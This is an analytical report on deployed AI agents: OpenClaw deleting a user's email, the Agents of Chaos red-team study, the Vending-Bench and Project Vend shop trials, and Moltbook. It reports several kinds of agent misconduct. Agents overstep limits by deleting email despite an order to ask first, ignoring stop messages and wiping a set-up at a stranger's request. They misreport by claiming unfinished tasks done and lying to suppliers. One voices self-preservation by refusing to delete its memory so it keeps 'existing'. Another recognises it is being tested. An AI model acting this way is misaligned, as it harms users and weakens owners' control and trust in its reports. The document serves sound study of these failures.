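On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue posted that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email even though she had told it to ask first, and the post spread widely. Yue was a Meta director of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

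Willison reproduced Yue's explanation and a screenshot. She had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". In the screenshot, she asks the agent at 18:00 what it is doing and tells it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it keeps issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the processes there.

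Reports disagree about how much email the agent deleted. Goldman wrote that it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. One visible command moved everything older than February 15 to the trash, except emails on a list to keep. "Entire inbox" is therefore probably an exaggeration, but the agent very likely deleted some emails, since Yue described watching it happen.

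The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. Yue attributed it to compaction, which is plausible because experiments have shown that summaries can keep a task but drop the rule attached to it. But she also told another user that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's files, that she might have missed one, and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". A leftover line could have contributed, and outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart without the full log.

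OpenClaw already had a safeguard against this sort of loss. Before compaction, it runs an extra turn in which the model can save important points to the memory files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this step "prevents context loss during compaction". In Yue's case, either the step didn't run, the model didn't save the rule, or the model saved the rule and later acted against it.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages had no effect, since she sent them while the deletion was under way. The harness may have held her messages until the run ended, which would be a fault in how the software handles messages, or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be a failure of the model. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations.

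Afterwards the agent apologized, wrote that it had saved a hard rule to show its plan and get approval before acting, and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise depended on the saved rule. A rule in a file is more likely to survive compaction than a chat message, but the model may still not follow it. OpenClaw's documentation now warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs users to approval settings and restricted environments for hard limits. A permission setting that blocked unapproved deletions would have worked even if the model had lost all of Yue's instructions.

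### *Agents of Chaos*

The clearest observations of OpenClaw in use come from Shapira and colleagues, a group led from Northeastern University, who ran six agents for two weeks in February 2026. They gave each agent its own virtual machine, which ran day and night, with persistent storage and a connection to the chat service Discord. The agents also had email accounts, could change every file in their workspace, and could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

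Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents, some cooperatively and others trying to make them fail. The group reports at least ten significant security breaches. It was looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists, so the results don't show how often such failures occur.

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. Some disclosed private information that they had declined to give when asked directly. Agents also reported finishing jobs that they hadn't finished. An agent named Ash tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its own email set-up, which had taken a long time to install. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. The agents also resisted some attempts at manipulation, and one refused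 to help forge an email.

#### How little the agents started by themselves

People initiated most of these agents' actions during the experiment, even though the agents had nearly everything that might seem necessary for independent action: a capable model, wide permissions, memory, a timer and continuous operation. The agents could have written a plan into the heartbeat checklist and worked through it one step every half hour, but they very rarely did. Even Ash, which had instructions to act autonomously, usually asked its owner what to do next.

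Faulty software is part of the explanation. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, and an upgrade on February 10 fixed only some of the problems. Even after repairing its set-up, however, the group saw no such self-directed work unless a person had explicitly asked for it. This is good evidence that a timer and broad permissions don't automatically produce initiative. But the evidence covers only six agents and two models from early 2026, and another model might behave differently with the same timer.

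Some activity that looked independent had a person behind it. Two agents once seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. The researchers later discovered that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. When they set up a similar exchange by telling two agents to answer each other, it lasted at least nine days. The agents designed a protocol for working together without being asked, so the model added new aims after a person had started the loop. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day.

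The model had no more control over stopping than over starting. During a dispute with one of the researchers, Ash said over a dozen times that it was done responding, and then responded to the next person who wrote. It could not ignore messages, because the harness called the model for each one. Ash also agreed to leave the server and kept to that for more than an hour, until its owner told it to stay.

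In the same dispute, Ash refused to delete its memory file, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". The model had a personality file in its context and was under pressure from someone demanding ever larger concessions. An exploratory study can't measure how much each contributed to this apparent wish to survive. Shapira and colleagues make no claim about the agent's inner experience. Ash later published its own account of the email episode on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents.

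#### Mirsky's scale

Shapira and colleagues use a scale from Reuth Mirsky, a co-author of the study, to compare the agents' powers with their judgment. The scale has six levels of autonomy, from L0 (none) to L5 (full). An L2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task without help. An L3 agent can also recognize when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person on its own initiative, rather than getting stuck and waiting for help.

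The group places its agents at L2. The agents could send email, install software and manage files, but they couldn't reliably tell when to leave a decision to their owner. The group based the rating on its own judgment of the cases, not on a scored test.

The agents did sometimes recognize a problem, but they did not always act on it. One became suspicious of a request to arrange a meeting with its owner and refused. Ash started two background programs with no end point and correctly listed what would go wrong with many more of them, but left the two running. When a second agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin, Ash accurately diagnosed the confusion but did not intervene.

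Ash also asked for confirmation before it wiped its email set-up, but it asked the stranger who wanted the message deleted, and the stranger agreed. The owner found out afterwards and had to reinstall everything by hand. An L3 agent would have to know whose decision it was as well as when to ask.

Routing software keeps a driverless taxi inside its approved area without any such judgment. The laboratory's agents had no comparable software, so staying within their limits depended on a model noticing when it had reached them. The owners could have enforced some of those limits, for instance by having the harness require their approval before any agent deleted an account.

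## Running a shop: staying on course over a long period

A timer and a gateway can keep an assistant running for months whether or not it does anything useful. An agent with a definite job can also keep running after it stops making progress. In a 141-hour test in the video game *Minecraft*, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, got further than any earlier AI system before an explosion destroyed its equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it did little but farm potatoes for the next several hours.

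Researchers use the term "long-term coherence" for the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over a long period. A shop is a good place to test it because each day's work is easy and the accounts show how the business is doing.

### Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine business. They chose a business in which each task is simple, so that a failure would have more to do with the length of the run than with the difficulty of any step.

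The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It can search the web, read and send emails, and check its money and storeroom. A second agent simulates a person doing the physical work, such as filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices. The main agent buys stock by emailing a wholesaler. Another model writes the wholesaler's reply, and the goods arrive a few simulated days later.

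The simulation calculates each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the month and the weather. Every product has a reference price, a usual level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales change with price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference would reduce sales by about 20%.

Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, any money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but the model received only the most recent 30,000 on each call. The harness dropped older text without compaction, so the agent had to save anything important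 in a scratchpad or one of two databases.

Each model had five runs. The table gives some of the results.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

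Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average net worth, but it failed to increase its net worth in two of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. OpenAI's o3-mini earned much less on average but made gains in four of its five runs.

The human baseline is weak because it comes from one five-hour run by a person new to the task. The run covered only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet was still selling after 102 days on average, so the person had less simulated time to earn money. A single run also can't show how much human results vary, although the participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played.

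#### How the runs broke down

Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. If the goods had not yet arrived, the agent got an error when it tried to fill the machine. A person could have waited or checked again, but the models often turned to something unrelated and never returned to the task.

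In its shortest run, Sonnet also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It announced that it was closing down, found that the $2 fee was still being charged to its account, and reported this to the FBI as a financial cybercrime. When the harness sent its standard message to continue, the model replied that the business was dead, but the harness kept calling it for more than 600 further messages.

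In its worst run, o3-mini began writing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them, and accomplished nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent increasingly furious demands to a supplier that had in fact delivered, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but it later reread an old email, noticed the date, restocked the machine and made some sales.

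Nearly all these models could place an order or restock a machine, but in the bad runs they failed to recover from a mistake. This is a good reason to treat coherence as a separate ability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of going off course. If it never recovers, its chance of still being on course after a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%. Halving the error rate raises that only to 16%. But if the error rate stays at 1% and the agent has a 50% chance of recovering each day it is off course, it will be on course about 98% of the time, because 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

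#### Did a full context window cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's context window filled up with the average day on which its sales stopped. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167. They concluded that growing input couldn't by itself explain the breakdowns.

The correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its window was full. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, because a model that uses many messages per simulated day fills its window on an earlier day and also has fewer days in which to sell.

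The gaps for individual models between the window filling and sales stopping are more convincing. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window was full. GPT-4o mini, tested separately with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, did worse with the larger windows. A full window therefore doesn't seem to have been the trigger. Missing information could still have contributed, since the harness dropped older text once the window was full, and Sonnet never retrieved the long daily summaries it wrote.

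### Vending-Bench 2

These results come from a test that Andon Labs has since replaced with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. A run now lasts a full simulated year and usually takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, deliveries come late and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

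The newest standings come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short mid-November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628.

The clearest improvement is in endurance. In 2025, the main models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. Andon Labs now finds that the best models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year. These models also get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

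Scores have risen quickly in some product lines. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 had ended with $35. Newer models don't always do better, though. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, although the published margin on Opus 5's score includes Opus 5.5's average.

The leading models could still earn much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Gemini 4 Carbon's score is roughly a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation, so it doesn't show what a real person would earn over the simulated year. The leading models already work steadily until the end, so much of the gap probably reflects business skill more than endurance.

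Fable 5.2's score is harder to interpret because the model recognized that it was in a test and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's collapse and a customer's complaint as parts of the test. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and because it bargained poorly, it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought that this caution explained only part of the poor result. Still, a model that doubts whether its customers are real may behave differently in an actual shop.

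A high balance can also come from bad conduct. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had paid its previous distributor about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, so deception isn't necessary for a high score. But a benchmark that counts only money doesn't reward honesty, and a real shop owner would care about more than the balance.

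### Project Vend: the first phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a little refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Its customers asked for discounts, unlike the simulated customers in Vending-Bench, who only chose whether to buy drinks.

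The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the workplace chat service Slack. It had tools for web searches, messages and notes. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for sensitive items, but the shop lost money. An employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost and sold many at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

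Customers talked Claudius into numerous discount codes and some free goods. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were about 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. When an Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

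Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes recorded a meeting with that team, also invented, in which it was told that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a person. After giving this explanation to the staff, it went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how it ended.

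### The second phase and later trials

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, reports that the shop was doing much better business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had opened branches in New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 had replaced the original model.

The agent also had better tools. Customer-management software tracked customers, suppliers and orders. The inventory system always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a browser let it check prices and delivery times. Claudius could also send payment links and collect the money before ordering.

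Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to follow procedures one of the most effective changes. When a customer requested a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also credits better instructions for reducing unwise discounts, and it thinks adding a separate agent for custom merchandise helped because the two agents had clearly divided jobs.

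Anthropic is much less impressed by the manager it added, an agent named Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

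The new set-up was still easy to mislead. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. In a vote on the manager's name, one person claimed, without evidence, to speak for a whole department, and Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the system.

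The improvement can't be attributed to any one change, since Anthropic altered the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months. Anthropic also acknowledges that its employees, who were the shop's customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Later trials have given agents larger businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in offices, where agents made all the business decisions and people helped with physical work for a fee. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a Claude-based agent that was given $100,000 and two human employees to run a whole shop in San Francisco. *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary by the software company ZenML, reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT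 model took over.

In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026, its page showed fifteen businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and had each lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence about how they will do over a year.

### Judgement, records or customers?

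When a shop run by an agent fails, the model may have made bad decisions, its records may have been missing or misleading, or people may have exploited its tendency to be helpful. The final balance doesn't show which of these happened. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending benchmark, makes the same point about end results in general and mentions work that attributes gains and losses to particular actions.

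A log of what was in the context window at the time is a good place to start. Andon Labs uses this to distinguish lies from slips of memory. It counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made up the number. The same check works for honest mistakes. Claudius kept charging $3 for a soft drink after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the neighboring employee refrigerator. The relevant fact was in the conversation, so this looks like bad judgement.

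Selling below cost is harder to classify. If Claudius hadn't been shown the purchase price, the problem was in the records, and displaying the price should help. But Claudius didn't look up the cost of the metal cubes before quoting a price, although it could have, and a model with better judgement would have done so.

In Vending-Bench, a misleading email that gave a delivery date but no time explains the first failed attempt to restock, but not why a model would then write to the FBI instead of checking the storeroom again. The simulated customers can't have caused these breakdowns, because they had no way to pressure the agent.

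Logs show what information was available, but a controlled replay would be better evidence of what caused the failure. Researchers would restart the agent from a point shortly before the failure and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change only this | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The model | A different model avoids the mistake with the same records and messages |
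| Records | The missing or misleading entry | The same model avoids the mistake once it has the right information |
| Exploitation | The customers' messages | The same model avoids the mistake when nobody pressures or deceives it |

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant discounts. If so, either a firmer model or less pushy customers would reduce the discounts, because they depend on both a customer's request and the model's inclination to accept it. Cash, a second agent built on the same model, also approved most requests for leniency, which supports the idea that judgement was part of the problem.

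A replay has to be repeated many times, because the same model can do well in one run and collapse in the next. If a model breaks down in one run out of five on average, a set of five runs will show no breakdown about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). A real shop can't repeat a week, so Andon Labs has developed what ZenML calls "digital clones", which copy a real deployment into a simulation that researchers can rerun.

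The blue-blazer episode would be a good candidate for a replay. Nobody seems to have been trying to trick Claudius when it first mentioned Sarah. But once it had invented her, later calls to the model could include the false conversation, and the model may have continued from it. A replay with that conversation removed would test this. If the claims to be a person stopped, the false conversation probably kept the episode going, although researchers would still have to explain why the model invented Sarah.

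## Moltbook: how much of the agents' behaviour was their own

Moltbook is a discussion forum whose rules allow only AI agents to post. In early 2026 its agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Every agent had an owner who could have told it what to write, and outsiders couldn't see those instructions, but many people took the posts as a sign that AI systems had begun to act for themselves. Researchers can replay a shop agent's mistakes because they control its model, records and customers, but they had no such control over Moltbook.

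### The first weeks

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, at the end of January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw. Once an owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent's heartbeat also prompts it to visit the forum.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours and were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day by January 31. One post opened a "Church of Molt" with 63 seats left for prophets, and its followers became known as Crustafarians. Other agents claimed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity", and the price of a related cryptocurrency rose 1,800%.

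Observers soon questioned how much of this behaviour was the agents' own. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the time, said the posts differed little from what language models had been writing since GPT-3. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone and that it showed about 17,000 people controlling the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let a person post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

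De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only 184,909 of the registered agents, about 12%, had posted or commented by early October. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

None of this shows how much influence owners had over the posts that real agents published. An owner might have dictated a post, suggested its subject, or known nothing about it.

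### Ning Li's timing test

Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, looked for the answer in the timing of posts. An agent that visits the forum only when its timer goes off should post at fairly even intervals. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which should make the intervals uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts, *s*, divided by their mean, *m*:

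CoV = *s* / *m*

Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours. The mean is 4.05 hours and the standard deviation about 0.11, so the CoV is about 0.03. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 1 and 30 hours. Its mean is 10.05 hours and its standard deviation about 12.0, which gives a CoV of about 1.2. (These figures divide the squared deviations by the number of gaps. Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do, gives 0.03 and 1.4.)

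Li classed authors with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. The calculation left out comments, because an agent can reply at once when another agent mentions it. It also needed at least five posts per author, which only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had. Li classed 15.3% of those as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the other 29.9% fell in between.

Li took this to mean that people were influencing more than half of the agents the test could classify. However, Li could not check the labels directly without a set of agents known to be acting with or without human prompting.

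### Irregular timing without a human

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but objects that irregular posting doesn't prove a human author. An agent may run off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because it hit a usage limit and had to retry, or because its owner's laptop was off. It may also visit on schedule without posting.

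Skipped visits alone can make the test give the wrong result. If an agent posts on a random fraction *p* of its visits, the number of visits from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits has a CoV of about 0.71 and is classed as ambiguous, even if its owner never intervenes. An agent would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

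The interval between visits also matters. Li gives it as at least four hours, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Moltbook instruction to check every 30 minutes. An agent that checked every 30 minutes, with a one-in-eight chance of posting each time, would post every four hours on average, with a CoV of about 0.94.

An interruption can push the CoV above 1, which skipped visits can't do in this simple model. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.4, so Li's test would class it as human-influenced. Moltbook itself shut down for 44 hours, according to Li. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second from the calculation but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the shutdown.

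Automated activity can also come in uneven bursts. Lewis describes an agent, void_watcher, whose posts and comments appeared in clusters separated by long gaps. It once published three different replies within about 1.1 seconds, too fast for a person to have typed them, roughly three minutes after the comments they answered.

Regular timing is ambiguous as well. An owner can tell an agent to advertise a cryptocurrency at every heartbeat, as Li acknowledges, and the agent would then look autonomous while saying only what its owner wanted. Li checked whether the wording of posts went with their timing, looking for promotional language, reports of completed tasks and forced talk about being an AI. There was almost no association between the two (a Cramér's V of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1). The characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts weren't associated with timing either. Li concludes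 that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That may be so, but the weak association also means that the content of the posts doesn't confirm the labels.

### The shutdown as a test

Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login, so owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the irregular agents were the ones people were actively directing.

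The result suggests that some owners were paying closer attention than others. But every agent needed its owner to log it in, regardless of who had been choosing its posts. An owner who enjoys watching an agent act alone might notice an outage within minutes.

The comparison may also be partly circular. An account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap in its record at least as long as the shutdown, which raises its CoV. Accounts that began posting later have no such gap. If Li included this gap when calculating CoV, some of the returning accounts were irregular because of the shutdown itself.

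Li's account of the event is also inconsistent. The printed start and end times of the shutdown are about 68 hours apart, not 44, and Lewis quotes Moltbook posts dated February 1 and 2, when the forum should have been offline. Li writes in one passage that the irregular agents came back first, and in another that the regular ones did, because they needed no manual work. Li acknowledges that the study took less than three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain. The details of the shutdown are too uncertain to support the main argument.

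### Where the viral themes came from

Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the forum. For each, Li used keywords to find the earliest matching post and looked at its author's timing. Li then compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart, assuming that a theme which depended on people would fade when they had to log in again.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in the theme's share of content | Li's verdict |
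|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | In between (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3% of the classified authors counted as autonomous. If the four classified first authors were drawn at random from that group, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of them was autonomous.

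The fall after the restart is also hard to interpret. Talk of "my human" fell more than talk of consciousness, yet Li attributes the "my human" talk to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had done for "your human". So a theme can evidently fade for reasons other than losing a human prompter. Thousands of new agents also joined after the restart, and the share of promotional posts rose, which would reduce the share of almost everything else.

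The method leaves much open, as the consciousness theme shows. Li dates the theme to a January 28 post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers the text consistent with careful human composition. An agent named Dominus probably posted it, since Lewis lists a post by Dominus about error correction that already had a comment the next morning. On the night of January 28, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software almost certainly sent the comment, and a model probably wrote it.

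Lewis treats such bursts as ruling out human puppeteers. They make it very unlikely that a person typed each comment, but an owner could still have told the agent to discuss consciousness with everyone it met, and one short instruction like that can lead to hundreds of comments at machine speed.

The most heavily automated accounts on the forum, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, produced 131,399 comments, or 32% of those Li had collected for the first period. Nearly all of them appeared on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which is some evidence against a single operator using a single script. The accounts were clearly automated, and they look much more like a flooding campaign than like four agents that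 independently began to comment heavily.

The 32% applies to Li's sample, not to all of Moltbook. The forum received about 3.86 million comments over the fourteen days, and these 131,399 are about 3.4% of them, though Li may have missed others from the same accounts.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) offers a general reason why such cases are hard to settle. If owners can give an agent any private instructions in advance, a single post that follows instructions can look exactly like one that doesn't, in its text, its timing and the replies it gets. Speed is a partial exception. If an agent responds to a public event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction, that suggests nobody prompted it at that moment, though it could still be following a standing instruction to comment on all breaking news. A slow response is not evidence either way.

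### What owners, instructions and other agents contributed

Studies that looked beyond timing give a better idea of where the behaviour came from. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says the agents aren't fully autonomous, because their owners write files that determine how they communicate and what they talk about. It adds that some owners probably give their agents a lot of freedom.

For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 others whose agents wrote posts unlike those of other agents. About 94% of the survey group had changed their agent's set-up, and most made changes at least weekly. One interviewee had focused his agent on the cost of food, then broadened its topic to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned votes and nobody flagged it as spam. These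 owners volunteered, so they were probably more involved than most, but their accounts show that owners can influence what an agent posts without dictating it.

Lai and colleagues also found that an agent's posts tended to become less varied over its first weeks. Agents whose posts stayed varied were more likely to have owners who valued originality and supplied a wide range of material. The study can't show that the owners caused the difference, but it suggests that some of the forum's novelty came from people.

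Moltbook's operators also influenced the agents' behaviour. Agents regularly fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it, so the company could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the instructions over 40 days. New limits on posting took effect at once. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved. Because these changes have known dates, they provide better evidence of what caused the agents' behaviour than the timing of individual agents' activity does.

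The agents' public descriptions, by contrast, predicted very little about what they posted. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, measured how similar each post was in meaning to its author's description. They set a threshold that only 5% of randomly paired posts and descriptions would pass, and 5.8% of the real pairs passed it. Owners may still have influenced the posts through the private file that shapes each agent, which is different from its short public profile. About 57% of all the posts in the data also had no room for a personality, because they were fixed-format messages for creating a digital token. Over 356,000 of these were posted on February 9 alone.

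Real exchanges between agents were rare. When one agent commented on another's post, the other seldom reciprocated. Li puts the rate at 1.1%, Feng and colleagues at 2.9% and Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3%, compared with at least 20% on human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. De Marzo and colleagues note that the forum as a whole still resembles human ones in some ways, such as how quickly attention to a post fades. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a study of the first three and a half days, cautions that such large-scale patterns can arise in many kinds of network, so they don't show that the agents formed a society.

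Ideas did sometimes spread from one agent to another. Lewis traces the word *isnād*, which refers to the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine to judge whether a saying of Muhammad is authentic. An agent named AI-Noon introduced it on January 29. AI-Noon worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, and its files included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. Within a day, eudaemon_0, an agent helping its owner build a security tool for agents, was applying the idea to the question of whom agents could trust. Lewis counts 4,618 later posts and comments by other agents that use the word, most of which credit neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0.

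One agent's owner supplied religious teachings, and the other's supplied a security project. As far as anyone can tell, the combination arose on the forum. An owner may have suggested it privately, but eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and it's hard to believe that a person influenced more than a few of them. People set the agents' interests, and the models probably worked out what those interests had in common, so neither "human" nor "autonomous" describes the result well.

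### *Generative Agents*: believability with parts removed

To learn more, researchers need agents whose instructions they know. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied agents on Moltbook whose files the researchers had written. Some were told to keep no memory between sessions. Others were given "FULL autonomy" and told to start conversations without waiting for human input, so they may look independent because they are following instructions.

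Two earlier experiments away from the forum are also useful. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by a ChatGPT model of the time. Each character began with a paragraph of description. The software around the model had three main parts:

- A memory stream recorded what the character observed, and the software retrieved entries that were recent, important or relevant to the present situation.
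- Reflection periodically drew broader conclusions from those entries, such as what a character cared about, and saved them as new memories.
- Planning gave the character a schedule for the day, which it could change when something happened.

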